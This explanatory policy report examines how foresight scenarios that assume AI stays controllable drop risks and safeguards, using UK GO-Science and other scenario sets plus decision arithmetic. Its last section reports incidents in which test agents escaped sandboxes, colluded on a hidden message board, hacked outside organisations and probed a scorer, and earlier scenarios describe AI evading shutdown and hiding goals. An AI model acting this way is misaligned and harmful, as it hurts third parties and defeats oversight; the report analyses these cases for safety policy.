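# Risks and policy options that disappear when foresight assumes controllable AI

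## What foresight scenarios are and what "controllable AI" means

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to test or design policy, not to predict. Governments, international bodies and business forums now publish foresight scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), and many of these scenarios assume that AI systems will do what people tell them, or do not address whether they will. This report examines the claim that this assumption changes the resulting policy advice. According to this claim, the analysis omits the risks that arise when control fails, so measures against those risks (public money for safety research, rules on computing power, limits on development) lose their justification, while advice on adopting AI and retraining workers remains.

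### How a scenario exercise works

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, and planners use several together. *The Futures Toolkit*, the UK government's manual for these exercises, warns that scenarios are neither plans nor predictions. Parts of several may come true, but none will come true in full.

Workshop participants first list the drivers of change, which are whatever is pushing the policy area in some direction, and then place each one on a grid that ranks it by importance and certainty. Drivers that are important and fairly certain need action now. Those that are important and uncertain become the critical uncertainties, and the scenarios differ mainly on these.

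A well-documented example for AI comes from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), whose team worked quickly with over 70 experts in 2023 to have material ready for the AI Safety Summit that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) sets out the full method. The team used desk research and workshops to list 27 sub-uncertainties, then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: what AI systems can do, who owns and has access to them, how safe they are, how widely people and firms use them, and the geopolitical context. Safety alone covers five questions: whether people can control a system's behaviour, whether anyone can interpret its inner workings, whether it copes with new settings, whether it matches society's values, and how far people have let AI run critical systems such as power plants.

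The team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each critical uncertainty, which formed the two ends of an axis. At one end of the safety axis, safeguards keep pace with development, and AI runs critical systems only where people have good reason to trust those safeguards. At the other end, safety work lags, developers deploy systems before fully evaluating them, and AI is in some critical systems because people put usefulness ahead of caution. GO-Science conceded that two-ended axes are "an unrealistically binary simplification", but they keep the next step manageable.

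Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared each end of each axis with the ends of all the others and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair of outcomes eliminates all 8 combinations that contain it. Experts judged, for instance, that high capability fits well with low safety, since safety measures tend to lag behind. Thirteen combinations remained, and a vote among experts helped to pick five that were diverse and interesting enough to develop.

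Only then did the team write the narratives, each of which had to explain how the world gets from the present to its particular 2030. Writing them brought back the detail that the two-ended axes had suppressed, and the finished scenarios carry scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high), shown here from the least safe to the safest:

| Scenario | Safety | Capability | Use | Access | Cooperation between countries |
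|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the five scenarios share the top capability score but differ widely on safety, so this set does vary how well people manage powerful systems.

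GO-Science wrote all five scenarios "policy off", meaning that the UK government does nothing new in any of them. This lets policymakers try out their own measures, but it also means that none of the scenarios is benign. GO-Science also held four drivers constant across the scenarios: the most advanced models keep improving, a few companies stay at or near the front, AI worsens existing harms such as disinformation, and machine learning spreads further through online services. It put more radical possibilities, including an AI system that outperforms all humans at every cognitive task, on a separate list of "wildcards" that planners can use as sudden shocks.

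The last step is to test policies against the set of scenarios. The government's template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), is a grid with policy options down the side and scenarios along the top. Planners mark each cell "Robust", "Modify" or "Will not work". A measure that they judge worthwhile in every scenario is a no-regret option. In 2023, GO-Science named three areas that it thought came close: reducing bias in AI models, building AI skills and awareness, and stronger international collaboration. A measure against a particular danger can show a benefit only in scenarios where that danger occurs.

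Other organisations vary the method. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) finalised the content of its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* scenarios in April 2025. It began with 25 parameters, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. One question that bears directly on control, "scalable alignment", is whether anyone knows a method that robustly makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when the systems are so capable that humans can no longer give accurate feedback.

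Another of CFG's parameters is whether the public can obtain a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the usual unit for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. CFG considered Grok 3's training run the largest of 2024, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Rules that use chips, data centres or amounts of compute to observe or restrict AI development are called compute governance. A further parameter is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have made binding commitments to restrict AI models above some threshold. Such a restriction would be a development limit, which is a rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on building AI systems above a certain level.

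CFG then discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. For example, it discarded futures with neither scalable alignment nor automated AI research, because it judged that AI systems in those futures would be less capable and alignment less critical. Those futures make up a quarter of the 512 combinations.

### Three kinds of control

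Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so "controllable" is not a single property that an AI system either has or lacks. They give the example of a delivery company. If one driver loses control of a truck, the company sends another and the goods still arrive. If an earthquake stops most of the drivers, the company itself has lost control of its deliveries. Low-level failures may or may not spread upwards. The Titanic sank because the iceberg ruptured five compartments, but it could have stayed afloat with four ruptured.

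It helps to separate three kinds of control in AI scenarios. Operator control holds when an AI system does what its developer or user intends and people can correct or stop it. Suppose an AI assistant is asked to tidy an inbox and deletes a year of emails. The user notices within a minute, restores the messages from a backup and withdraws the assistant's access. Operator control failed in part, because the assistant did not do what the user intended, but the user could still correct and stop it, and society at large noticed nothing. In a more damaging case from December 2025, according to Chin and colleagues, the AI agent Kiro deleted and rewrote an environment at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, which led to an outage of more than 13 hours; the agent had permission to do this only because of a human mistake. The most serious failures of operator control produce AI systems that act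 on their own, pursue aims nobody gave them and work around attempts to stop them.

A satnav that sends a driver down a closed road because its map is old fails in a different way. The device computes a route to the address the driver typed in, and the driver can ignore it or switch it off at any moment. The failure is in effective oversight, which requires the people responsible for a system to notice its errors and be able to act on them in time.

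Such lapses are common and are known as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. The AI system did not resist correction. Because this was an annotation task, the result is weak evidence of how often trained control-room staff would make the same mistake, but it does show that a working off switch does not help if the person overseeing the system sees no reason to use it. A lapse that causes only a detour when a road is closed becomes an oversight failure in critical infrastructure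 when it happens in a power grid or a payment system.

These two kinds of control overlap somewhat, since a wrong output is also something the user did not intend. They differ mostly in what has to be fixed when they fail. If operator control fails, engineers have to change the system's behaviour or the means of stopping it, whereas if oversight fails, the people around the system need enough attention, time, training and authority to intervene.

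Collective control is the broadest of the three. It holds as long as people together still steer the economy, the state and culture. Suppose employers use AI to sift job applications and applicants use AI to write them. Nobody has lost control of an AI system, since each system does what its user wants and a recruiter can overturn any single rejection. Yet who gets which job depends less and less on anything a person wrote or read. An employer who went back to reading every application couldn't keep up, and an applicant who went back to writing by hand would send out fewer than everyone else. Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, and at levels of ability far below superintelligence. If the pattern in hiring spread to lending, news and public administration, people would slowly lose influence over society as AI replaced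 human work and decisions, even without an AI takeover. This is called gradual disempowerment.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the successor to the 2023 set, lists much the same three routes to a loss of human control: misaligned systems that actively cause harm, malfunctions in systems that run critical infrastructure, and the gradual outsourcing of decisions.

### Misalignment and loss of control

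Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under the training conditions. Misalignment can also arise when developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

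The coin-collecting agent was misaligned but harmless, so misalignment alone is not loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Other definitions are looser. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, regardless of how hard it would be to regain that ability. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites an AI policy practitioner who called the concept "poorly defined to date". The stricter definition is better for reading scenarios, because the deleted inbox might already count as loss of control under a looser one.

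Loss of control in the strict sense can still happen in two ways, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) labels active and passive. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, which is a severe and lasting failure of operator control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions because competitors do so or because they trust the results, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. This is a failure of effective oversight when it happens within one organisation, and becomes closer to a loss of collective control when it happens across a society.

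One kind of control can exist without the others, so a scenario set can assume one and leave another open. CFG's "scalable alignment" concerns operator control, specifically the developer's. A "yes" on that parameter means that AI systems share their developer's goals, but leaves open whether anybody else has a say in those goals. In its 2023 work, GO-Science listed controllability and control over critical systems as separate sub-uncertainties but put both on a single safety axis, so they rise and fall together. It put public involvement in shaping how AI is used, the item closest to collective control, on the axis for use. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" can therefore combine the highest safety score with a strong public backlash against automation. The systems work as their owners wish, but the safety score doesn't show whether the public can do anything about the consequences. The difference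 is starker in one scenario from the 2026 set, where AI systems generally act as intended but people lose influence as they delegate more of the key decisions.

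## How an assumption of control removes scenarios and policy options

The assumption that AI is controllable can enter a scenario exercise at three points: when planners choose the axes, when they decide which values on those axes to explore, and when they turn the narratives into advice.

### Where the assumption enters

A foresight exercise that does not vary control over AI cannot produce scenarios that differ in it. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only how capable the most advanced AI systems become. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario includes scores for nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 means roughly human level, and has two variants with a different mix of abilities. In the most extreme variant, superintelligence,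 AI systems score above 5 on seven abilities and 5 on the other two.

The description of that variant covers what might produce such systems (better algorithms, AI help with research, more data and computation) and how they might outdo people. They could work faster, on a larger scale and more accurately, or do intellectual work that people cannot do at all. The description does not cover whether anyone could direct, correct or stop them. In the scenario it builds on, AI systems pursue broad strategic goals, revise those goals when circumstances change, and collaborate with people "where necessary". The scenario leaves open who decides when collaboration is necessary, which is a question about control.

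But the paper has a narrower purpose than most scenario sets. The OECD, which published it, presents the four scenarios as a baseline for analysing future developments and their impacts. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to them and do not consider the set exhaustive. Studying control requires an account of capability to start from, and GO-Science seems to have used this one. Its 2026 capability descriptions match the OECD's almost word for word in places, and it combined them with five further axes. The omission becomes an assumption of control only when somebody treats the four scenarios as exhaustive and tests policy against them.

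Other exercises have an axis for control but could explore only the end where AI is controllable. Planners often fix an axis this way, and the UK's Department of Health and Social Care did so openly with capability when it adapted the 2026 GO-Science scenarios. It wanted to know how the health system should deploy advanced AI, so it took the technology as a given and used only the three scenarios in which AI at least matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. A planner could fix control the same way. If CFG had fixed its yes-or-no question on "scalable alignment" at yes, its 512 combinations would have dropped to 256 before anyone discussed which were plausible.

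The department also changed the control axis. In the original, the axis covers whether AI will remain controllable and act as intended, and how effectively malicious actors will exploit it. In the health version, it covers whether governance frameworks can manage risk without constraining competitiveness. If they can't, that could mean that AI systems have escaped control, or only that the rules constrain competitiveness.

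A foresight exercise can also include a scenario in which control fails but make no recommendation about it. The department kept the scenario in which the leading AI system conceals its goals. It then examined all three scenarios for capability and readiness, value and sovereignty, and competitive positioning, and for effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity. None of these headings specifically covers what a hospital should do if its AI system works against the people running it, though someone could still raise the point under the health system or patients. The published case study shows how such advice could be missed, but it doesn't list the advice that resulted, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

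GO-Science makes no recommendations for any of its scenarios. It warns that AI could cause serious, potentially existential harm without government intervention, but leaves departments to work out which intervention is needed. Whether a narrative about lost control leads to any measure therefore depends on each department.

### The UK scenarios with control assumed

The 2026 set makes it possible to follow the assumption through a complete exercise. GO-Science now uses six axes, because it separated the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use AI, and it renamed the safety axis "Security". The scores in the headings of the five narratives are:

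| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI that beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks. At 3 it matches most people at most tasks, and at 5 it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. High distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that access is cheap. High displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers rather than assisting them. The scores are rough. Slow Burn's distribution score, for example, is 2 in an annex but 3 in the narrative.

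Suppose a planner assumes that AI systems will stay under control and therefore keeps only the scenarios that score 4 or 5 on Security. Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy remain. The planner loses Open Frontier, the only scenario in which freely downloadable models rival the best commercial ones, and Take-Off, the only scenario with a capability score above 3.

The planner meant to fix only one axis but also shortened three others. Capability and distribution now stop at 3, and displacement stops at 4. Adoption and cooperation still run from 1 to 5. The remaining scenarios cover the full range for testing policy on AI uptake and nearly the full range for testing policy on jobs, but none includes AI that greatly exceeds human ability.

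The filter removes highly capable AI partly because GO-Science still expects high capability to go with low security, and partly because of which five scenarios the team wrote. In the 2023 set, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, so the same filter would have kept it. For 2026, GO-Science merged that scenario with "Unpredictable Advanced AI" to make Take-Off, and lowered the safety score to 1 to fit its themes better. With only five scenarios, one such decision determines whether very capable AI passes the filter.

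The filter is also crude because the Security axis combines control with crime and war. A government might be confident that AI systems will do what their operators intend and still worry about terrorists. Such a government would have no reason to discard Open Frontier, where much of the trouble comes from criminals and hostile states.

A more careful version keeps all five scenarios and deletes only failures of operator control, where AI systems act against the people running them. In Slow Burn, that removes little more than agents that unexpectedly delete emails or documents. In Open Frontier, it removes rogue systems that gather resources, coordinate many copies of themselves and evade shutdown. That scenario still includes criminals and hostile states with AI that can run cyberattacks lasting weeks.

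Removing the failures of operator control changes Take-Off the most. The leading system no longer has hidden goals or sabotages work that could limit its autonomy, and there is no leaked memo about it trying to copy itself to an outside server. The scenario still includes an arms race as tense as the Cold War, unemployment above recession levels, and a US partnership between government and companies that controls the most advanced AI. People still approve recommendations they struggle to understand, although the system making them is now honest.

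Assuming control affects even Augmented Growth, the safest scenario. In that scenario, dangerous incidents drove progress on technical safety, and earlier misuse and malfunctions persuaded countries to cooperate. A planner who assumes control from the start keeps the good outcome but rules out the malfunctions, and with them part of the explanation for the two scores of 5.

The two versions leave different futures to plan for:

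| Feature | All five scenarios | Only Security 4 or 5 | All five, operator control assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems evade shutdown or hide their goals | Yes | No | No |
| Attackers generally outpace defenders | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unemployment rises above recession levels | Yes | No | Yes |
| People override AI less and less | Yes | Yes | Yes |

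The last row comes partly from Transformation Economy, where AI systems generally work as intended but human influence over decisions still erodes. Neither version of the assumption of control removes this row, because both concern the behaviour of AI systems, while the row describes a loss of collective control.

The careful version better estimates what the assumption alone removes. Protecting a model from theft and supporting people who lose their jobs still make sense after the deletions. Tests for hidden goals and arrangements for shutting down a system that resists no longer have a purpose. The crude version overstates the loss for any government that takes misuse seriously, though it may be closer to what happens in a workshop where participants find Take-Off too far-fetched and leave it out.

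### When a safeguard is worth its price

Simple arithmetic shows why such measures depend on the scenarios that contain the failure. Suppose a measure costs C. A failure of control has probability p and would cause a loss L, and the measure would cut that loss by a fraction r. The expected saving is p × r × L, so the measure pays for itself only if

p > C / (rL)

As an illustration, a measure might cost 1 billion pounds and reduce the cost of a 2,000 billion pound failure by 5%, so that r is 0.05. The measure would then save 100 billion pounds if the failure happened. The threshold is 1 divided by 100, or 1%, and the measure is worthwhile if the failure is more likely than that.

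If the probability of the failure is 5%, the government pays 1 billion for an expected saving of 5 billion. At 0.5%, the expected saving is 500 million, so the measure is too expensive at 1 billion but well worth buying at 100 million. At zero, nothing is saved and the measure isn't worth buying at any price. A sceptic can therefore support cheap precautions against a danger they think very unlikely, but none against one they have ruled out. Leaving the failure out of the scenarios has the same effect as setting its probability to zero, even if nobody ever stated that probability.

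The inequality applies whether C is a research budget or the cost of a delay. If the measure also brings a benefit B whether or not control fails, such as better protection against hackers, the threshold falls to (C − B)/(rL). In the example, a side benefit of 400 million lowers it from 1% to 0.6%. Once B exceeds C, the measure is worth taking even if control never fails.

### Choosing without probabilities

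Many foresight teams decline to estimate probabilities. GO-Science puts the likelihood of its scenarios outside the scope of its work, as do Hobbs and colleagues. Planners without probabilities can compare regret, which *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) defines as the difference between the outcome a decision-maker gets and the best outcome that was possible. They find the largest regret each plan could cause in any future, then choose the plan with the smallest such regret.

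A hypothetical example compares two plans across five futures. Control holds in three of the futures and fails in two. Plan A, a fast rollout with few safeguards, scores 10 in each future where control holds and −40 in each where it fails. Plan B puts some resources into safeguards and scores 8 where control holds and −10 where it fails.

| | Control holds (three futures) | Control fails (two futures) | Largest regret, five futures | Largest regret, three futures |
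|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Score 10, regret 0 | Score −40, regret 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Plan B | Score 8, regret 2 | Score −10, regret 0 | 2 | 2 |

Across all five futures, a planner can miss out on at most 2 points by picking B but as many as 30 by picking A, so B is the better choice. If the planner drops the two futures where control fails, picking A never misses out on any points, so A becomes the better choice even though the plans and their scores haven't changed.

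One future in which control fails is enough to produce this result, because the regret rule depends only on the worst case, however unlikely it is. This also makes the rule cautious. If the planner had a probability of failure, A would have the higher expected score whenever that probability was below 6.25%, but the regret rule would choose B even at 0.1%.

The rule has another weakness: adding a plan that it would never select can change which plan it does select. Suppose someone adds a reckless plan that scores 45 where control holds and −200 where it fails. Its largest regret is 190, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best available score in the controlled futures to 45, which makes the largest regret 35 for A and 37 for B. A now wins when all five futures are included. Planners who use this rule therefore have to justify their list of plans as well as their list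 of futures.

Climate economists have used the method for years despite such problems. They often disagree about which version of an integrated assessment model, which combines the climate and the economy, is right. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes a 2012 study by Iverson that compared policies under different assumptions about, among other things, climate sensitivity, which is how strongly the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide. If he had kept only the low values, the comparison would probably not have shown what a slow policy costs on a more sensitive planet. The same review finds that another common rule, choosing the plan with the best worst-case score, is often too conservative, and that no method for deep uncertainty gives a unique answer. In the example here, that rule gives the same result as regret, favouring B when five futures are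 considered and A when only three are.

### What a larger set of scenarios cannot repair

Five futures are very few, and a natural remedy is to test plans against thousands. In the method described in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019), analysts use computers to stress-test a strategy over a very large number of plausible paths, rather than trying to predict better. They then look for the conditions that matter most to the strategy's success or failure, and those conditions become the scenarios. The analysis starts from a plan and finds the futures in which it would fail, whereas GO-Science wrote its futures before anyone brought a plan.

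For Plan A, such a search should quickly find the condition "control fails", because the plan loses 50 points there. But it can find that condition only if control varies in the model. If the analysts fixed control at the start, ten thousand runs would show in detail how Plan A performs under different growth rates, prices and adoption speeds, but none would show how it performs when control fails. The method does help in another way, because it also draws on assumption-based planning, in which analysts list what a plan takes for granted and ask what would happen if each assumption proved false. That list should include the assumption that AI systems will do what their operators intend.

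The statistician Leonard Savage called the simplified part of reality that an analysis covers a "small world". French (2015), in *Cynefin*, uses the idea to explain where analyses go wrong. An analyst chooses a small world, builds and studies a model of it, and then applies the conclusions to the real world. New uncertainty enters at that last step, because the analyst may have ignored something relevant when choosing the small world. French complains that many published studies treat a 95% confidence interval as if it covered every source of error, when it covers only the errors inside the model.

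An analysis of AI policy that assumes control holds can be entirely correct under that assumption and still overstate a plan's value. Suppose Plan A scores 10 if control holds and −40 if it fails. With a 5% chance of failure, the expected score is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40, or 7.5, but the analysis would report 10 and nothing in it would reveal the difference. Every model leaves things out, so an omission is not in itself a mistake. French's test is how small the modelled world can be while still serving the purpose of the analysis. A study of how many nurses to retrain may be able to leave out the possibility that control fails, but a study of whether to let AI systems run a power grid must include it.

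French considers using several small worlds side by side, which is close to what a scenario set does. He finds that this is not entirely straightforward and that decision-makers can struggle to interpret the output.

### Monitoring and no-regret measures

GO-Science advises departments to ask how they would know which future they were heading towards, and what they would have to measure to find out. Departments that assume AI will be controllable would see no reason to measure whether it is, because monitoring is useful only if some possible result would lead people to act differently, and they already take the result for granted.

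The two plans can show how much a warning system is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that control fails. Without a warning, B is the better choice, with an expected score of 6.2 against 5 for A. A perfect warning system would let the government choose A when control was going to hold and B when control was going to fail, raising the expected score to 8. The warning is therefore worth 1.8 points, and the government should be willing to give up as many as 1.8 points to get it. If the chance of failure is 2%, the warning is worth 0.6 points. At 0% or 100%, it is worth nothing, because a planner who is certain that control will hold chooses A regardless, and one who is certain that it will fail chooses B. Monitoring is therefore of no use to either planner.

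Real monitoring would be worth less than these figures. In Take-Off, the leading system is good at deception, incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work, so the indicators might not show a problem until late. But even imperfect evidence can be useful to someone who starts with some doubt about control. Suppose an incident is ten times as likely if control is failing as if it is holding. Someone who put the chance of failure at 1% before the incident should put it at about 9% afterwards, while someone who started at zero stays there because ten times zero is zero. People can change their minds about an assumption, but by then they may have failed to fund the reporting that would have alerted them to the incident.

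Once planners exclude futures where control fails, the remaining scenarios differ only in factors such as adoption, jobs and cooperation, so a sensible department would monitor those. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying plans to observable triggers. For example, planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI automates more than half of AI research. That trigger concerns capability, so planners would need a separate one for control, such as a confirmed case of an AI system evading shutdown.

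The assumption of control has the opposite effect on the search for no-regret options, where it makes measures look better than they are. A no-regret measure has to be worthwhile in every scenario, so removing scenarios can never make a measure fail and often allows one to pass. If each of 100 measures had an independent 80% chance of being worthwhile in any given scenario, about 33 would pass a test with five scenarios and about 51 would pass with three. These numbers are only indicative, because real scenarios are not independent.

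When a planner uses only the scenarios with high Security scores, the extra measures that pass as no-regret options are the ones that depend on control. One example is a subsidy for putting AI agents in charge of payment systems. A planner might judge it worthwhile in Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, perhaps with conditions attached. In Open Frontier it would expose payments to rogue systems, and in Take-Off it would hand them to an AI with hidden goals. The subsidy therefore counts as a no-regret option only if the planner leaves out those last two scenarios. The case for retraining, the sort of advice that accompanies the World Economic Forum's jobs scenarios, depends much less on the assumption of control, because AI displaces some workers in all five scenarios.

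Safeguards fare badly in the no-regret test even when all five scenarios are included. A rehearsed procedure for shutting down a resistant AI system costs money in every future but helps in only some, so it cannot be worthwhile in all of them unless it has other uses. GO-Science also suggests a looser test, giving priority to actions common to more than one scenario. The shutdown procedure would pass this test with all five scenarios, since it would help in both Open Frontier and Take-Off. It would fail if only the three controlled scenarios were included, because it would not help in any of them.

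Governments already turn disaster scenarios into lists of capabilities they need, as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency does, but the lists always exceed the budget. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends choosing capabilities that are valuable across many possible futures or that protect against the most severe ones at low cost. A cheap shutdown procedure could meet the second criterion even if it is useless most of the time. But planners can apply that criterion only if they have kept the severe futures among their scenarios, and the paper warns that governments may otherwise prepare for a narrow or biased range of futures.

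There is also a practical argument for keeping the unpleasant scenarios. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, experience suggests that planning for harder futures often produces tools that also work in easier ones, so planners should not anchor on comfortable futures just because they seem probable. This argument is stronger for some measures than for others. A team that can respond to a rogue AI system can probably also respond to an ordinary cyberattack. A ban on building certain systems has no such second use, and if those systems would have been safe, it prevents any benefits they would have brought.

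### Can invented probabilities justify anything?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability that people will lose control of advanced AI. Critics can reasonably object that anyone who wants a safeguard need only make up a probability above the threshold, or lower the threshold by exaggerating the loss. Raising the assumed loss from 2,000 billion pounds to 200,000 billion lowers the threshold in the earlier example from 1% to 0.01%, and very few people would claim to know that the true probability is lower than that. The same method could support a safeguard against almost any catastrophe someone can describe.

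French takes seriously the related worry that people know so little about some probabilities that they are effectively unknown. The economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty and distinguished it from risk, where people know the probabilities. French observes that if the figures a group finds plausible range from 0 to 1, a calculation will settle few issues. The 1% threshold lies inside that range, so the group could not use the formula to decide whether to buy the safeguard.

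But the objection also applies to zero, which is an invented probability too. Zero is more extreme than 1%, because it rules out every safeguard, however little it costs, and no later evidence can shift it. If a planner doesn't know the probability, that is a reason to keep the scenario. Using the inequality also doesn't require anyone to defend a precise figure. People only have to say whether they think the probability is above or below 1%, and those who disagree can then argue about why.

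Choosing by regret still doesn't solve the problem of the imaginary catastrophe. Someone who dislikes Plan B can invent a sixth future in which the delay it causes leads to a score of −1,000, and Plan A will win again. The best protection is to hold every future to the same standard, whichever policy it favours. GO-Science had experts and peer reviewers test whether its scenarios were plausible and coherent, and Take-Off and Augmented Growth both passed. A future in which safeguards themselves do serious damage should go through the same review and be included if it passes.

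Critics have a stronger case against r, the share of the loss that a measure would prevent. The example used 5%, which was as invented as any probability. If the measure prevented only 0.1% of the loss, it would save 2 billion pounds if a failure occurred, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 50%.

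## Autonomous AI systems as actors

Policy analyses usually start by listing the actors whose choices the policy has to anticipate, such as states, companies, criminals and the public. They treat AI as something these actors use. If an AI system does harm, the analyst looks for whoever wanted the harm or treats it as an equipment failure. Deleting failures of operator control from the UK scenarios leaves the same picture, because the criminals and hostile states who use AI remain.

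To a planner, an AI system is an actor if it chooses between courses of action over hours or days, without a person directing those choices, in ways that people must respond to. It doesn't have to be conscious or have ambitions of its own. AI systems acted in this way several times in the summer of 2026, during tests of their hacking skills.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents have to break into software. An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own. In ExploitGym, it proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that customers get. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct access to the internet.

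According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that let them install software, and used them to get out onto the internet. They also turned the service into a message board, where agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart could help one another. On 10 July, an agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

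Two researchers from the AI evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

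Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to reconstruct the flags without doing the hacking. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI (2026) at first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

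Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity on the board was "clearly unethical" and left. Another hesitated because nobody had authorised it to attack a real company, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs, as Axios also reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the installation service caused an outage. The people handling the outage did not know the message board existed, and their repair wiped it by accident. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one.

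Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, stopped it and announced the breach on 16 July. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own models were responsible. A day earlier, an alert had flagged unusual use of credentials at OpenAI, where agents had meanwhile gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July. The company has software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

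OpenAI then restricted access to the model behind most of the attack and paused a form of training on the models it was preparing for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted its rival Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The review began on 23 July and found all three incidents within a day. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the end of the month, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

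In the test covered by ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test, so the models had nothing to escape from, despite the headline.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to gain further access. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one,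 then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic called these cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited what it could see. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies that were shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

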